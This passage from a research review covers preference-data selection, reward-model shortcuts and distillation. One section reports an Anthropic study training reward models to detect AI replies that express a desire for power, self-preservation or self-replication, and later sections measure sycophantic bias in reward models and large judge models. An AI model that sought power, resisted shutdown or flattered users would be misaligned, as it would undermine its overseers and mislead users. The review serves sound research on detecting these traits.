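In the easiest pairs, the rejected reply is therefore the one with a gushing, childish style, while in one of the hardest, the preferred reply has that style. A model that had learned only to avoid the style would have a low loss on the easiest pairs and a very high loss on that hard one. Nine pairs are too few to show how common this is, and some broader evidence counts against a simple explanation. Across the dataset, none of the measures tested (the length of the replies, the difference in their lengths, ArmoRM's scores and GPT-4's ratings) clearly separated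 easy pairs from difficult ones.

Difficult pairs tended to have longer replies, and their verdicts tended to agree less with ArmoRM's scores. The lower agreement matters because ArmoRM also provided the scores in the experiment on model size. A policy that learns from verdicts that conflict with ArmoRM's scores should get lower scores from ArmoRM, whatever its capacity.

The benefit of leaving out difficult pairs does not depend entirely on this scorer. Gao and colleagues' method, *Selective DPO*, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback and does better than ordinary DPO on benchmarks that do not use ArmoRM. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the win rate of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model from 12.5% to 28.9%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 15.5% to 25.3%. After a correction for length, the gains were smaller, from 15.1% to 27.1% and from 18.2% to 24.9%. The researchers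 acknowledge that the method favours longer responses. Leaving out difficult pairs evidently does not stop a student from learning to write at length, and it could encourage this if the shorter reply wins in many of the discarded pairs.

Some of the pairs discarded as too difficult were also useful. On a test of school mathematics, the Mistral model scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. When the researchers kept the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50%, the score recovered to 28.6%. They attribute part of the drop to formatting, because the model often gave the correct answer in a conversational form that the test did not accept. They attribute the rest to the missing mathematical pairs.

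Difficult pairs, as a group, lowered these policies' scores from several automated judges. The experiments do not show what the policies learned from those pairs. Gao and colleagues did not use counterfactual pairs to test this. For example, they did not add gushing phrases to a good answer and check whether the implicit reward fell.

### Training on the difficult pairs instead

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They use a model that has already had preference training to compute the implicit reward gap of every pair, then keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The loss falls as the gap grows, so these are the pairs with the highest loss. Both methods rank pairs by the same quantity, computed with different models, but they keep opposite ends of the ranking.

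Qi and colleagues favor small gaps because DPO gives little weight to pairs the policy already orders confidently, so the policy learns more from pairs with a gap near zero. This argument assumes that gaps are not negative. But their ranking uses the signed gap, so it begins with pairs that the selecting model orders opposite to their labels. DPO gives those pairs even more weight, which is harmful if the label is wrong.

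They tested the method on four datasets, first by training reward models with 2 billion parameters. The table gives these models' accuracy, in percent, on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

| Training dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (Reddit comments) | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
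| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

The hardest tenth beat a random tenth in every case, but the full dataset was better than both in three of the four. Selecting the hardest tenth worked better in DPO training of an 8-billion-parameter policy. After a correction for length, the policy trained on the hardest tenth of Skywork had a win rate of 20.6%, against 19.6% for a random tenth and 18.1% for the full set. On UltraFeedback, the hardest tenth and the full set both had a win rate of 18.4%.

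Length does not explain the gains. The selected Skywork pairs were somewhat longer than average, but a reward model trained on the longest tenth scored only 73.0%.

These results are evidence against the idea that difficult pairs are generally beyond a small model's capacity. If they were, a model with 2 billion parameters should have learned less from them than from random pairs. The largest gain was on RewardBench's difficult conversations, where training on the hardest tenth of Skywork gave 77.9% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for a random tenth and 68.9% for the full set. One possible reason is that a model can judge most easy pairs correctly with a simple rule, while difficult pairs include the exceptions that force it to learn something better. On reasoning questions, however, the full Skywork set gave 83.5% accuracy and the hardest tenth only 61.4%, slightly below a random tenth.

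The two papers agree about the extremes. When Qi and colleagues trained on only the hardest 5% of SHP, accuracy fell to 62.8%, well below the 68.8% from a random tenth. Wrong or arbitrary verdicts are the more likely cause, and the nine examples printed in the other study suggest that the hardest pairs would contain them. A shortage of data was probably not the cause, because the hardest 5% is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the tenth of UltraFeedback that gave 73.3%. Gao and colleagues found that training on too few of the easiest pairs also gave poor results. Both findings would make sense if the most useful pairs lay between the trivial and the mislabelled.

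The conflict remains for pairs that are difficult but not extremely so. Adding the next-hardest 5% of SHP raised accuracy from 62.8% to 70.6%, although according to the first paper these pairs should be harmful.

The papers may be selecting different pairs. Gao and colleagues compute losses with models trained on the other half of the same dataset, so a pair is difficult if it doesn't fit that dataset's patterns. The second method uses a model trained on other preference data, so a pair is difficult if general preference training isn't enough to predict the preferred response. Pairs from a dataset with an odd but consistent style would count as easy under the first method and difficult under the second.

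However, both papers report that changing the selecting model made little difference. Gao and colleagues found similar orders of difficulty across models, and Qi and colleagues obtained RewardBench scores between 74.9% and 75.9% with three different selectors. Neither paper compared the two kinds of selector, so this explanation is untested.

Qi and colleagues report beating a method they attribute to the earlier paper, but they describe it as choosing pairs by policy margin and a reward model's uncertainty, which is not how Selective DPO works. They also kept 10% of the pairs for every method, whereas Selective DPO keeps about half. Running both methods on the same student and dataset, after people had checked the labels, would be a fairer test. For now, the findings are compatible only if "difficult" means different things in the two papers, and high loss alone is not good evidence that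 a judgment exceeds a model's capacity.

### Reward models that improve abruptly with size

The experiments so far used general preference data, which mixes value judgments with arithmetic, translation and punctuation. Kundu, Bai and colleagues studied subtler judgments in an older Anthropic paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They trained reward models to recognise replies in which an AI system expresses a desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication, shows a taste for risk, or insists on having its own identity.

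They generated almost 99,000 questions to bring out these traits, including ones about how the system would like to become more influential. A model with 6.4 billion parameters wrote two replies to each question. A 175-billion-parameter model then judged which reply better fit a written principle, such as showing less desire for power. The training target was the probabilities it gave to the two replies. These probabilities record how close each decision was, which a single choice would not.

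The researchers trained reward models with 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters on the same data. They tested each model on nine sets of questions, most of which asked whether the system would make a certain statement, such as that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its goals. A reward model passed an item if it scored the harmless answer, "No" in this example, above the risky one.

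Accuracy jumped somewhere between 52 and 175 billion parameters rather than rising steadily with size, although the 52-billion-parameter model already did reasonably well on a few traits, including the desire for power and the taste for risk. The desire for survival was the easiest trait to detect.

Kundu and colleagues then replaced the specific principles with general ones about what is best for humanity. Reward models trained on judgments based on these general principles learned to detect the traits well only at 175 billion parameters. Even at that size, they preferred the harmless answer to questions about self-identity only about 60% of the time.

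The smaller models had still learned something from the general verdicts. Even small models did rather well on a separate test of comparisons where four crowdworkers had agreed which reply was more harmless. This looks like partial learning, in which a small model picks up the more obvious part of a judgment, such as open harmfulness, but misses the less obvious part, such as an implied ambition.

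Another experiment in the same paper shows that a problem in the data could easily be mistaken for a lack of capacity. It varied the size of the model that wrote the replies and kept the questions, the principles and the judging model the same. Reward models trained on replies from a 175-billion-parameter model never became very accurate, even when they also had 175 billion parameters, and they showed no clear jump. Among reward models of that size, the ones trained on replies from the smallest model did best.

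Kundu and colleagues tentatively suggest that two replies from the large writer may have said much the same thing in different words, so the judge had to choose between them based on sentence structure. The reward model could then have learned "spurious patterns" unrelated to the traits. Raising the writer's sampling temperature, which makes its word choice more random, had almost no effect, and they suggest this is because it varied the wording but not the ideas. If they are right, the judge's verdicts were based on superficial features, and a larger student would only have learned those features more accurately.

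The jump may be less sudden than it looks. There were only five model sizes, and the last was more than three times as large as the one before, so a fairly gradual improvement between them would appear as a jump. The tests also record only which of two answers scores higher, so if many questions are about equally hard, a steady change in the scores can reverse the result on most of them at about the same point.

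The training replies were also ordinary conversational answers, while most of the test answers were just "Yes" or "No". Smaller models may have recognised the traits in conversation but failed to apply the judgment to the new format. The thresholds were measured on models from 2023 or earlier. With better pretraining, a current model with far fewer than 175 billion parameters might pass the same test.

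### GPT-4's value judgments in students of five sizes

Much smaller student models did well when the judgment named the value at stake. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) collected 31,000 everyday situations and had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on each. The list for lying to protect a friend's feelings includes honesty, which opposes the act, and the friend's well-being, which supports it. GPT-4 produced 218,000 entries, each with a short explanation and a verdict of support, oppose or either. Three annotators checked a tenth of the data, and all three agreed with 87% of the verdicts.

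The researchers trained Flan-T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters to reproduce these judgments. Crowdworkers then rated output from these models and from GPT-4 on 700 entries from situations outside the training data.

| Model | Correct on support or oppose (%) | Correct explanations (%) | Correlation with human ratings of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 72.3 | 75.9 | 0.28 |
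| 220 million | 86.3 | 86.9 | 0.30 |
| 770 million | 90.3 | 90.3 | 0.31 |
| 3 billion | 92.0 | 92.6 | 0.30 |
| 11 billion | 92.6 | 94.8 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 (teacher) | 93.1 | 94.7 | not measured |

The results in the first column look like an effect of capacity that levels off at a fairly small size. All the students had the same training data, and the smallest made four times as many errors as the teacher. By 770 million parameters the gap had shrunk to less than three points, and beyond 3 billion there was little left to gain. The column shows no abrupt jump like the one in the Anthropic study, but this task was also easier. The student only had to decide whether a named value counted for or against an action, whereas a student judging the two replies to the grieving friend's situation would first have to notice that a fear of being a burden is relevant.

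Word associations could account for part of the success. Most acts that involve a lie conflict with honesty, and most illegal acts conflict with a duty to follow the law. Sorensen and colleagues did not test a model that was given only the value and a few keywords.

In one example, the student model responds to context. Given "Leticia kisses Marco", it judges that consent could either support or oppose the act. When the description adds that Marco does not agree, it judges that consent opposes the act. The 3-billion-parameter student also beat guessing on five kinds of ethical question from another dataset, without any training on them. On the harder version of that dataset's questions about everyday morality, it scored 64.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. It had learned more than the particular entries in its training data, though its accuracy was far below the 92% it reached on the kind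 of judgments it was trained on.

Increasing model size did not fix the weak results in the last column. The researchers wanted the students to predict whether people would consider a value relevant to a situation, but they had no human relevance ratings to train on. They used the values GPT-4 had listed for a situation as positive examples and values it had listed for other situations as negative examples. A student could therefore do well in training by predicting what GPT-4 would list. When 18 people rated each of 700 entries for relevance, the students' scores correlated only weakly with the share who called the entry relevant, and the largest student had the lowest correlation. The researchers suspect that its scores were overconfident. The more basic problem is that the training labels did not measure human judgments of relevance, and extra capacity could not make up for that.

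The same paper shows how the evaluation method can make a student look better than it is. When crowdworkers compared whole lists of values, they preferred the 3-billion-parameter system's list to GPT-4's 55.5% of the time. The researchers then changed the system's settings, without retraining the model, so that it listed about 11 items instead of 8. Its overall win rate rose to 58.0%, and its win rate for accuracy rose from 58.9% to 69.0%. With only 5 items, its overall win rate was 39.0%. Raters clearly favoured longer lists, and GPT-4's averaged 7 items, so some of the students' apparent advantage over their teacher probably came from length. Length was not the only factor, since the smallest student listed 8.5 items on average and won just 32.0% of its comparisons.

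### Teaching the reasoning along with the verdict

Later work gave students more of the teacher's reasoning. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) used teachers with 70 and 123 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 student with 3 billion. The teachers wrote out their reasoning about a moral situation before giving a verdict, either by deriving a conclusion from first principles or by applying a psychological theory of values together with the ethics of care. The student learned to reproduce the whole text, with an added penalty when its reasoning differed in meaning from the teacher's.

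In principle, this removes one of the main obstacles to learning from preference pairs, because the student is shown the deciding consideration instead of having to infer it from thousands of verdicts.

Before this training, the student was close to guessing on some tasks. One task was to judge whether a named value supports or opposes an act, using a two-way version of GPT-4's judgments from Sorensen and colleagues. The student was right 50.8% of the time when asked directly and 55.6% when asked to reason from first principles. It evidently could not make much use of a request to reason carefully, since the same instruction raised its accuracy on a set of questions about moral duties only from 51.3% to 53.7%, while a 12-billion-parameter model went from 59.3% to 73.8%.

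Distillation raised the student model's accuracy on all three datasets that Chakraborty and colleagues tried, and closed much of the gap to the larger models. Its low scores beforehand therefore did not show the limit of what it could learn. Results from Flan-T5, an older model of the same size, support this. After it was trained, crowdworkers rated 92.0% of its verdicts on the same kind of judgment correct, though the two tests scored answers differently.

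It is less clear that the reasoning was responsible. The main comparison is between the student before and after distillation, not between a student that learned the reasoning and one that learned only the verdicts. Chakraborty and colleagues also did not vary the student's size. A student can learn to write in the style of careful moral reasoning while reaching its verdict by a shortcut. Editing the decisive fact in a situation and checking whether both the reasoning and the verdict change would help to distinguish this from reasoning that determines the verdict.

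## Tests of which features trained reward models rely on

A reward model that gives high scores to long replies may be rewarding something other than length. If the longer replies in a test set are also more accurate, a model that rewarded only accuracy would still score them higher. To find out which features a trained model relies on, researchers have to change one feature of a reply and check whether the score changes.

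A feature can also predict the training labels without the model using it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) showed this in *UNMASK* with classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" raises the odds of a contradiction label by a factor of 2.86. They removed such cues without changing how the sentences relate. The predictions of BERT, a small language model, depended on nine of the ten cues tested. RoBERTa, which is similar in size and was trained on the same examples, depended on six and ignored the contradiction cues that BERT used. The difference therefore probably comes from pretraining.

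### Rewriting a reply twice

The padded reply about the grieving friend is half of a counterfactual pair that a person could write by hand. To make thousands of pairs, researchers ask a language model to do the rewriting, and it rarely changes only what they asked for. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typing errors, whatever the instruction. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, devised a way to cancel such side effects. They want to measure

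effect of a feature = average of [ r(reply with the feature) − r(same reply without it) ]

where r is the reward model's score. Comparing an original reply with its rewrite would mix in the effect of the corrected typing errors. Instead, they have GPT-4o rewrite the reply to remove the feature, then rewrite the result to put the feature back, and they compare the two rewrites. Both are free of typing errors, so the errors no longer affect the difference.

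The researchers tested the method on film reviews, using a feature that shouldn't affect the score: whether the review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with one. One such review, which opened "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite, which opened with "Great", scored −5.6, as did the second, which opened with "It" again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Over the whole set, as the researchers added more errors, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero and the simpler estimates became steadily worse.

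The method assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's own effect. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because models tend to add information when they lengthen a reply and cut some when they shorten one. For example, a shortened version of the 110-word reply about the grieving friend might omit the meal left at the door, which is part of what makes the reply good.

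Length was one of the first shortcuts that researchers suspected in preference training. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal, Xu and Durrett found that response length correlated with the labels in preference datasets. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the length bias reported in reward models since then may be an artefact of simple comparisons between long and short replies. For several leading reward models, comparing average scores gave a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did. In a reward model whose developers had tried to remove its length bias, they found that the bias had fallen less than the simple comparison implied, and that the model may have begun to penalise complexity.

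### Five features that people and reward models weigh differently

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to compare reward models with people. They tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, GPT-4o produced 100 pairs of replies, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged every pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models trained on the same preference data.

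The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They preferred the longer reply in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They preferred the reply with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. They chose the vague reply about 61% of the time. Disagreement was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. It was lowest for list structure, at about 15%, because people liked lists about as much as the reward models did. The reward models chose lists in 89.5% of pairs.

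These percentages can reflect a missing judgment as well as a shortcut. People disliked jargon, but the reward models chose it slightly less than half the time, which is close to no preference. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, those preference rates alone would produce disagreement on about 49% of pairs. So rather than using jargon as a shortcut, the reward models seem not to have learned people's dislike of it.

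In the sycophancy comparisons, people chose the more agreeable reply about half the time, and the reward models chose it only slightly less often. Yet the models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. They may have been responding to something other than agreeableness.

Some of the disagreement is noise in the human verdicts. Judging from the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report, the three raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a majority and about 22% of the sycophancy pairs. No reward model could match these verdicts very closely. Raters agreed much more about vagueness, with about 57% of verdicts unanimous, but those raters were the researchers themselves, because the questions were about language processing research and needed expert knowledge.

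The pairs did not always isolate the feature being tested either. In the paper's example of added length, the short reply says that exercise is good for the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The long one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so a model could have preferred it for the extra information rather than the length. For removing list structure, the appendix mistakenly repeats the instruction for removing agreeable language. If that instruction was actually used, the result for lists is unreliable.

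A preference rate also doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A reward model that added a hundredth of a point for a list would score the response with the list higher in every pair that was otherwise tied, but the bonus would almost never outweigh a difference in quality.

The training data explain some of the preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the label favoured the list in 65.5% of the cases where only one reply used a list. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Favouring lists therefore helped a reward model match the labels, while favouring jargon helped very little. Length correlated with the training labels about as it did with people's verdicts on the rewritten pairs. Since people mostly rejected the longer replies, the labels don't obviously explain why the reward models preferred them. That preference could have come from the language models that the developers started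 from, or from features that accompany length in the training data.

The four reward models had 2, 3, 8 and 27 billion parameters. Bharadwaj and colleagues report only averages over the four, so their results don't show whether the smallest model relied on these features more than the largest. Even separate figures would have been hard to interpret, because the two smaller models belong to a different series from the two larger ones and probably had a different training recipe.

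The researchers also tested three large general models as judges. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic reply in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. A student trained on such judges' verdicts could learn to favour agreement just by reproducing them accurately, so using a larger student would not help. The reward models, which had mostly learned from other labels, did not show this excess.

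### Hedging and vagueness

Tests of reward models suggest that hedging and vagueness have opposite effects on the score, although people who worry that small models learn to reward caution often treat the two as one habit.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used an openly available reward model to score answers to questions about capital cities, worded with different degrees of confidence. Plain statements scored highest, averaging 4.03. Adding an assurance such as "I'm certain" lowered the average to 0.82, and hedging with a phrase such as "I think it's" lowered it further, to −1.86.

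Zhou and colleagues then looked for the source of the penalty in the human preference data used to train that model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. When a hedged text was paired with a plain one, raters chose the hedged text 9% less often. Raters didn't favour expressions of certainty, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty.

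That conclusion rests on a correlation, and it has the weakness that double rewriting is meant to remove. Hedged answers may be wrong more often. When language models answered multiple-choice questions in another part of the same paper, 32% of their hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of those they expressed with certainty. A rater who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected more of the hedged answers. A reward model trained on such ratings could then learn to use directness as a proxy for correctness.

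Later tests changed the expressed confidence but kept the answer the same. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes adding confidence scores to the replies in RewardBench. ArmoRM, the reward model that Gao and colleagues used as a scorer, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO both systematically favoured replies with high confidence scores.

*One Bias After Another* reports similar results for newer reward models. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct and incorrect answers to questions from four benchmarks. They argue that a good reward model should prefer a plain answer when it is right and a hedged one when it is wrong. On one broad test of knowledge, the five reward models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer between 2.4% and 37.6% of the time. When the correct answer was hedged, the rate at which they chose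 it over a plain wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The one exception to the pattern was an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute, which preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers.

Reward models do not favour hedging if hedging means admitting uncertainty. They do seem to favour vagueness, though the evidence for that is weaker. It comes mainly from the 100 pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, and list structure may have contributed to the result. In their printed example, the vague reply is divided under short headings, such as "Objective and Significance" and "Prospective Trajectories", while the specific reply is ordinary prose. If the instruction to be vague regularly produced headings, the two rewrites would also differ in format, and double rewriting would not cancel that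 difference.

A student that learned from these reward models would probably mention many general considerations and state them all without hedging. That would be a poor way to advise someone about a grieving friend. It is accurate to say that the friend "may" be afraid of being a burden, because only she knows whether she is. None of these studies tested uncertainty about another person's feelings, and a reward model that penalises "I'm not entirely sure" before the name of a capital city might not penalise "may" in advice like this.

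### A small and a large reward model from the same pipeline

*One Bias After Another* also allows a direct comparison of sizes, because two of its five reward models, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, started from language models in the Qwen3 family and went through the same reward training.

| Test | 0.6 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with a user's wrong answer (%) | 43.1 | 23.7 |
| Sides with a user's right answer (%) | 84.0 | 95.9 |
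| Loss of accuracy when the right answer is hedged (points) | 30.6 | 23.1 |
| Loss of accuracy when the right answer is verbose (points) | 11.8 | 13.9 |
| Correlation between preferred confidence and correctness | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Variation in accuracy with the position of the right option, in mathematics (standard deviation, points) | 17.2 | 7.8 |

The smaller model did worse on every test except verbosity. The test of agreement used only questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first when the user suggested nothing. On these questions, the smaller model switched to a user's wrong suggestion almost twice as often as the larger model.

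The smaller model's verdicts seem to be less stable in general, and any change to the prompt can alter them. Sycophancy alone does not explain its results, because a model that always followed the user would agree whenever the user gave a right answer. This one did so only 84% of the time, on questions it had previously answered correctly.

The results for hedging support this reading. When both replies gave the same wrong answer, the two models had nearly the same preference. On the broad knowledge test, the smaller model chose the hedged version 2.9% of the time and the larger one 6.1%. But when the choice was between a hedged right answer and a plain wrong one, the smaller model chose correctly 30.9% of the time and the larger one 55.6%.

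A simple explanation is that both models penalize hedging by a similar amount, but the smaller one gives right answers a smaller lead over wrong ones. Suppose each model takes one point off a reply that hedges. If the right answer hedges, and would otherwise lead the wrong one by 0.8 points in the small model and 1.5 in the large one, only the small model will score the wrong answer higher. The small model would then make more mistakes because it is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though it had learned the shortcut no more strongly. Comparing the size of the penalty with the size of the lead could show whether a model has a stronger shortcut or weaker judgment, which can't be determined by counting mistakes alone.

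Size also poorly predicts how often models outside this pair favor wrong suggestions. The Allen Institute's 8-billion-parameter model favored them 58.3% of the time, more often than the 0.6-billion-parameter model did. Differences in training data or the underlying language model evidently matter at least as much as size.

The effect of the data is clearest in the length results. The researchers took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477. An older reward model, which Zhou and colleagues had tested, chose the correct solution over a wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was short, no better than guessing, and 83.7% of the time when it was expanded. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was long. The Allen Institute's model had the largest drop, from 81.2% to 56.2%.

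Developers trained the newer models on data chosen to avoid rewarding length, and the researchers think this overcorrected. Some of the expanded solutions may also have been worse, since the model that expanded them had only 8 billion parameters and could have introduced mistakes or confusion. Either way, the claim that reward models prefer length no longer holds in general. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter model did not prefer length, as it should have if models naturally fall back on length when they cannot follow a judgment.

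### Shortcuts that researchers planted

A more controlled way to study shortcuts is to put one in the training data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this with lists and bold text in *From Lists to Emojis*. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, after deleting every reply that contained the format they planned to add. They then added a few pairs whose replies differed only in format, and labelled the formatted reply as better. After training an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture, they tested it on 200 new pairs that also differed only in format.

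| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses the list (%) | Chooses the bold text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 57.5 |
| 0.14% | 71.5 | 61.0 |
| 0.35% | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| 0.70% | 77.5 | 88.0 |

A share of 0.14% is only about 100 pairs, and 0.70% is about 500. The result is still close to what the compression account predicts. In each planted pair, only the format explains the label, so a model that ignores format can do no better than guess. The rule "prefer lists" is short, and the remaining data contain no lists that would contradict it, so a model of any capacity should learn it.

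The answers in each test pair also had identical content, so the test shows only how format affects the choice between otherwise equal answers. A model that chose the list in 77.5% of such pairs might still prefer a good answer in prose to a bad answer in a list. The researchers show a few examples in which GPT-4 preferred worse content because of its formatting, but they don't report how often this happened.

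Even without planted pairs, the reward model slightly preferred bold text, which did not appear in its preference data. The preference may have come from the language model it started from, which had already learned to follow instructions.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also ran the format test on existing judges. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, with emojis in 86.75% and with an affirmative tone in 88.75%. ArmoRM chose bold text in 98% of pairs but was almost neutral about lists. The biases were milder in UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels than in data where GPT-4 gave a single overall verdict. The researchers suggest this is because GPT-4 rated each UltraFeedback reply separately for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities before the ratings were averaged. Changing how the teacher gives its verdicts might therefore weaken a shortcut without changing the student.

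*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tests policies, not reward models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers planted shortcuts in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. Comparing the three model sizes can show whether larger models resist the shortcuts better.

In one task, some pairs of solutions to mathematics problems had certain common words, such as "number", only in the preferred solution. Raising the share of such pairs from 10% to 90% did not reduce the accuracy of models trained with DPO, which went from 67.4% to 68.0% for the smallest model and from 86.0% to 86.8% for the largest. The models may still have learned to use the words, since the test measured only correctness and adding "number" to a correct solution doesn't make it wrong.

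Another task asked questions about a passage, and the preferred response in the planted examples was always "no answer". The type of training made a large difference. Models trained to imitate the preferred responses did much worse when planted examples rose to 90% of the training data. The largest model fell furthest, from 47.2% to 7.0%, and the smallest fell from 44.2% to 12.2%. With DPO, the largest and smallest models barely changed, and the middle one fell from 31.3% to 25.0%. Shuieh and colleagues think larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive. These figures give little reason to expect size to protect a model from a shortcut that nearly all its training data support.

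### What the opening of a reply gives away

The last kind of test removes text instead of rewriting it. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut every response in a preference dataset to its first half or less and trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on what was left. On RewardBench, the model trained on full responses scored 75.9%. Training on the first half gave the same score, and training on the first 40% gave 76.4%. The score fell to about 70% only when they kept a third or a quarter of each response.

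They also trained reward models on GPT-4's separate ratings of UltraFeedback responses. For honesty, accuracy was 87% with either the full responses or only the first 40%, and 76% with only the first tenth. It seems unlikely that anyone could judge the honesty of a whole answer from its first tenth, so this model was probably relying on something other than honesty.

Cutting each response to a fixed percentage of its length keeps the longer one longer, so a reward model could still use length. The responses in UltraFeedback also come from several language models, and an opening sentence may reveal which one wrote it. If one language model's responses are usually more honest than another's, a reward model could often pick the more honest response by recognising which model wrote it.

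The equal overall scores also hide large changes in individual categories. Training on only the first 40% of each response lowered accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary conversations from 80.7% to 70.4%, but raised accuracy on reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0%. Cutting off the end of a solution, where the final answer usually is, should not teach a model to reason better, so the gain more likely comes from some cue that separates right from wrong solutions in that part of the benchmark. The drop on conversations suggests that the later parts of a reply contained something useful.

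A judgment based on only the first half of a reply can still reflect the teacher's reason for preferring it. The first half of the 110-word reply about the grieving friend, for example, already explains that she may be afraid of being a burden. The opening is often enough to predict the verdict, but the results don't show that a model trained on full responses ignores the rest. Qi, Qiu and colleagues also trained reward models of only one size. If a much larger model gained from the second half of each response and the small one did not, that would be better evidence that the small model was missing part of the judgment.

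## What small models keep when they imitate a strong model's answers and verdicts

Developers can train a small model on a stronger model's judgment without collecting preference pairs. They have the strong model write several thousand replies to people in situations like the grieving friend's, then train the small model to reproduce them. A reply contains far more information than a one-bit verdict, but nothing in it marks which features matter. The small model could reproduce the gentle tone, the length and the word "may" without learning the reason for suggesting a message that needs no answer.

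### When a better teacher produces a worse student

The strongest available teacher does not always produce the best student, a phenomenon researchers call the capacity gap. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured it in pretraining, with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of predicting the actual one. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, after which further improvements in the teacher made the student worse.

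The researchers fitted a formula to the results that predicts a student's loss on real text to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, and L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. N is the student's parameter count, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are fitted constants. Everything after the first L_T is the student's imitation error. It shrinks as N or D increases, and it grows as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher's predictions are harder to match.

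A better teacher therefore has a lower loss but leaves a larger imitation error, and the student's loss is the sum of the two. In an invented example, a teacher with a loss of 2.6 leaves an error of 0.10, so the student's loss is 2.70. A teacher with a loss of 2.4 leaves an error of 0.20, for a total of 2.60. A teacher with a loss of 2.2 leaves an error of 0.45, and the total rises to 2.65. In the measured curves, the student's loss also falls and then rises as the teacher improves.

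The formula includes the teacher's loss but not its size. A teacher no larger than the student could therefore be too strong for it, if the teacher had trained on much more text. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in learning capacity, which includes both the functions a model can represent and how well training finds them. Their formula does not separate these two causes, but it predicts that more text reduces the imitation error, so at least part of the gap can close without a larger student.

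A weak teacher can also harm its students. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which also studied pretraining, found that teachers with 3.8 and 8 billion parameters improved their students' predictions. A teacher with half a billion parameters made its students less accurate and less confident when training weighted its predictions heavily.

### How much the gap matters in practice

After pretraining, students more often copy a teacher's written reasoning than its probabilities. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that students with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers. They did better when trained on a mix of long and short reasoning, or on a mix of answers from large and small teachers. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a strong teacher's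 reasoning may be too long, too complex or too different in style for a small student to absorb.

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran these experiments and also compared the students with their own performance before distillation, which the earlier work had not done. On five mathematics benchmarks, most students got worse whichever teacher they copied, so the earlier comparison had mostly shown which teacher did less damage. The students had already been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers suggest that imitating new solutions disturbed skills they already had.

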